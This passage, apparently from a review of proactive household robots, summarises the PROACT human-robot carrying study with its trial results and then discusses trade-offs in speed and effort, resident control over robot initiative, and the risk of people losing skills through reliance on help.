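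The simplest controller yields to these forces. *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2026) uses one in which each push speeds the robot up and simulated drag slows it down. After the software filters the sensor's signal, a steady push of F newtons moves the robot at F/25 metres per second, so 10 newtons moves it at 0.4 metres per second. The robot helps hold up the box, but it will not keep moving unless the person keeps pulling.

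This robot tended to get stuck in corners until the person manoeuvred it out. This probably happened because someone walking ahead round a bend pulls the far end of the box across the inside of the corner, and the robot follows the pull towards the wall. Its collision software slows it as it nears the wall, to at most 0.1 metres per second at 20 centimetres. To avoid getting stuck, the robot would have to swing wide before the bend, but nothing in a controller that only follows forces would make it do so.

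Yang and Mavrogiannis's system, PROACT, adds a prediction of where the box should go next. They trained a neural network on recordings of 31 pairs of people carrying a 27-kilogram object like a stretcher. The network receives the last three seconds of the box's movement and a line on the floor that marks the route, with no timing. It predicts how two people would move the box over the next second, including how they would turn it, and updates this 20 times a second. The robot then combines the prediction with the person's push:

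target velocity = predicted velocity + velocity from the push

If the network predicts a speed of 0.5 metres per second forwards and the person pulls back with 10 newtons, the target speed drops to 0.1 metres per second. The robot can therefore start a turn by itself, and the person can still slow it down or change its direction.

Six people from the researchers' own group carried a storage box through a small course with several turns, 18 times each. A third controller planned a fast, smooth path along the same route but had no data on how people carry things. These are the results of the 108 trials:

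| Controller | Successful trials | Time (s) | Average force (N) | Work through the box (J) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields only | 36 of 36 | 20.1 | 13.4 | 115.4 | 0.50 |
| Plans the path | 35 of 36 | 18.8 | 9.3 | 59.2 | 0.84 |
| PROACT | 35 of 36 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 47.1 | 0.84 |

PROACT was 12.9% faster than the yielding robot and cut the physical work by 59.2%. But the path planner achieved about four-fifths of that reduction, so most of the benefit came from the robot moving towards the goal at all. Predicting how people move added a smaller gain, some of which may be due to chance because there were only six users.

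The two predictive robots also accelerated more sharply. In both failed trials, the box began to oscillate before the robot's suction gripper lost its grip. A slow, noisy force signal can cause this oscillation, because the robot corrects a movement that has already ended and then reacts to its own correction.

Teams were 7% faster when the robot started behind the person, perhaps because people at the front have less reason to wonder where it is going. However, the robot already had the route in every trial. A resident who changed their mind and headed for the bedroom would have to pull against the robot until somebody gave it a new route. The box weighed only 3.75 kilograms, so it is also unclear how well PROACT would handle heavier objects, such as a wardrobe.

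### Faster, easier or more pleasant

| Study | Speed | Success | Physical effort | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | Fastest without a robot | More errors with the on-request robot than alone | Lower with the proactive robot | Two-thirds chose the proactive robot |
| Escape room | No overall difference | Lower with the proactive robot, but possibly by chance | Not measured | No overall difference in ratings |
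| PACT | Not measured | Generally higher with questions | Not measured | No real users |
| PROACT | Fastest with the predictive robot | Nearly equal | Lowest with the predictive robot | Not measured |

A company would withdraw the tower robot if it judged it by completion time, but would sell the proactive version if it judged it by the survey. Either decision could be right, because b means different things to different users. A warehouse may want to save time, while a resident with a bad knee wants fewer trips round the table. PARTNR's human-robot teams were also slower than one person alone, so the reason to use a household robot may have to be the effort it saves.

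Preferences are also incomplete evidence. The tower builders chose a favourite after a single session, when the robot was new and made hardly any mistakes. In the carrying task, which had no survey, people used less force with PROACT, but the box moved less smoothly. Someone carrying a tray of full glasses might prefer the slower robot. Yang and Mavrogiannis are running a larger study that asks users for their views.

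### Who sets the level of initiative

The robot can estimate p, but b, h and c describe what matters to the person, so in a home the resident should normally set them. Older people interviewed for *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* wanted the user to control the technology and decide what it may do. Few residents will want to enter numbers, but they could sort chores into those the robot may do unasked, those it must ask about and those it should leave alone.

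A single setting that ranges from "quiet" to "helpful" would work badly. Suppose a resident finds questions so annoying that c rises to 1.5, more than the help is worth. Asking is then worse than waiting, so the robot should act only if it is more than 80% sure and otherwise wait. Turning questions off should therefore make the robot do less, but a careless designer might have it guess more often instead.

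The maker should still set some limits, because a resident can't judge every risk. For example, a robot shouldn't guess about medicines, whatever its settings. Families and care companies may want the robot to take more initiative than the resident wants, since it saves them time, but the resident has to live with the mistakes. If two people share a kitchen and disagree, the robot could ask first about any chore that either of them has reserved.

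Settings matter less when people can easily refuse help. A person carrying a box with PROACT can overrule it with a tug, and a worker can leave a bolt in the gripper if the robot offers it too early. Horvitz's program disappeared if the user said "no" or closed the email. But once a robot has rearranged a cupboard, undoing the change takes ten minutes, and some residents can't do it at all.

### When the robot always does it

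Even help that a person wants can do harm if it becomes a habit. A resident recovering from a hip operation, for example, may need to practise carrying plates. Let d be the harm from the practice they lose each time the robot takes over a chore. The value of acting is then pb − (1 − p)h − d. If d is greater than b, the robot should wait even when it is certain what the resident wants.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes how a robot that anticipates every need leaves people with fewer decisions to make. Over time, even without any pressure, they may defer to it or lose confidence in their own abilities. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robotic coaches for older adults, warns that taking over tasks older adults can still do could make them vulnerable in new ways. Participants in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) said caregivers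 could lose skills too.

These concerns are mostly unmeasured for household robots. The better evidence comes from aviation, driving and surgery, where studies cited in *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) found that people's skills declined as they relied on automation. The paper develops assistance that keeps people learning. None of the four 2026 experiments lasted long enough with real people to detect such a decline. A longer trial could measure what residents can do without the robot before it arrives and again six months later.

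Patel and Chernova's method uses how often people build on a type of help, instead of undoing it, to estimate whether they accept it. In the robot's records, a resident who has given up correcting it, or who physically can't, would look the same as one who is satisfied. The robot would become more certain that the resident accepts its help, and ask less often. It could check by occasionally leaving a chore undone for a while, to see whether the resident does it and how.
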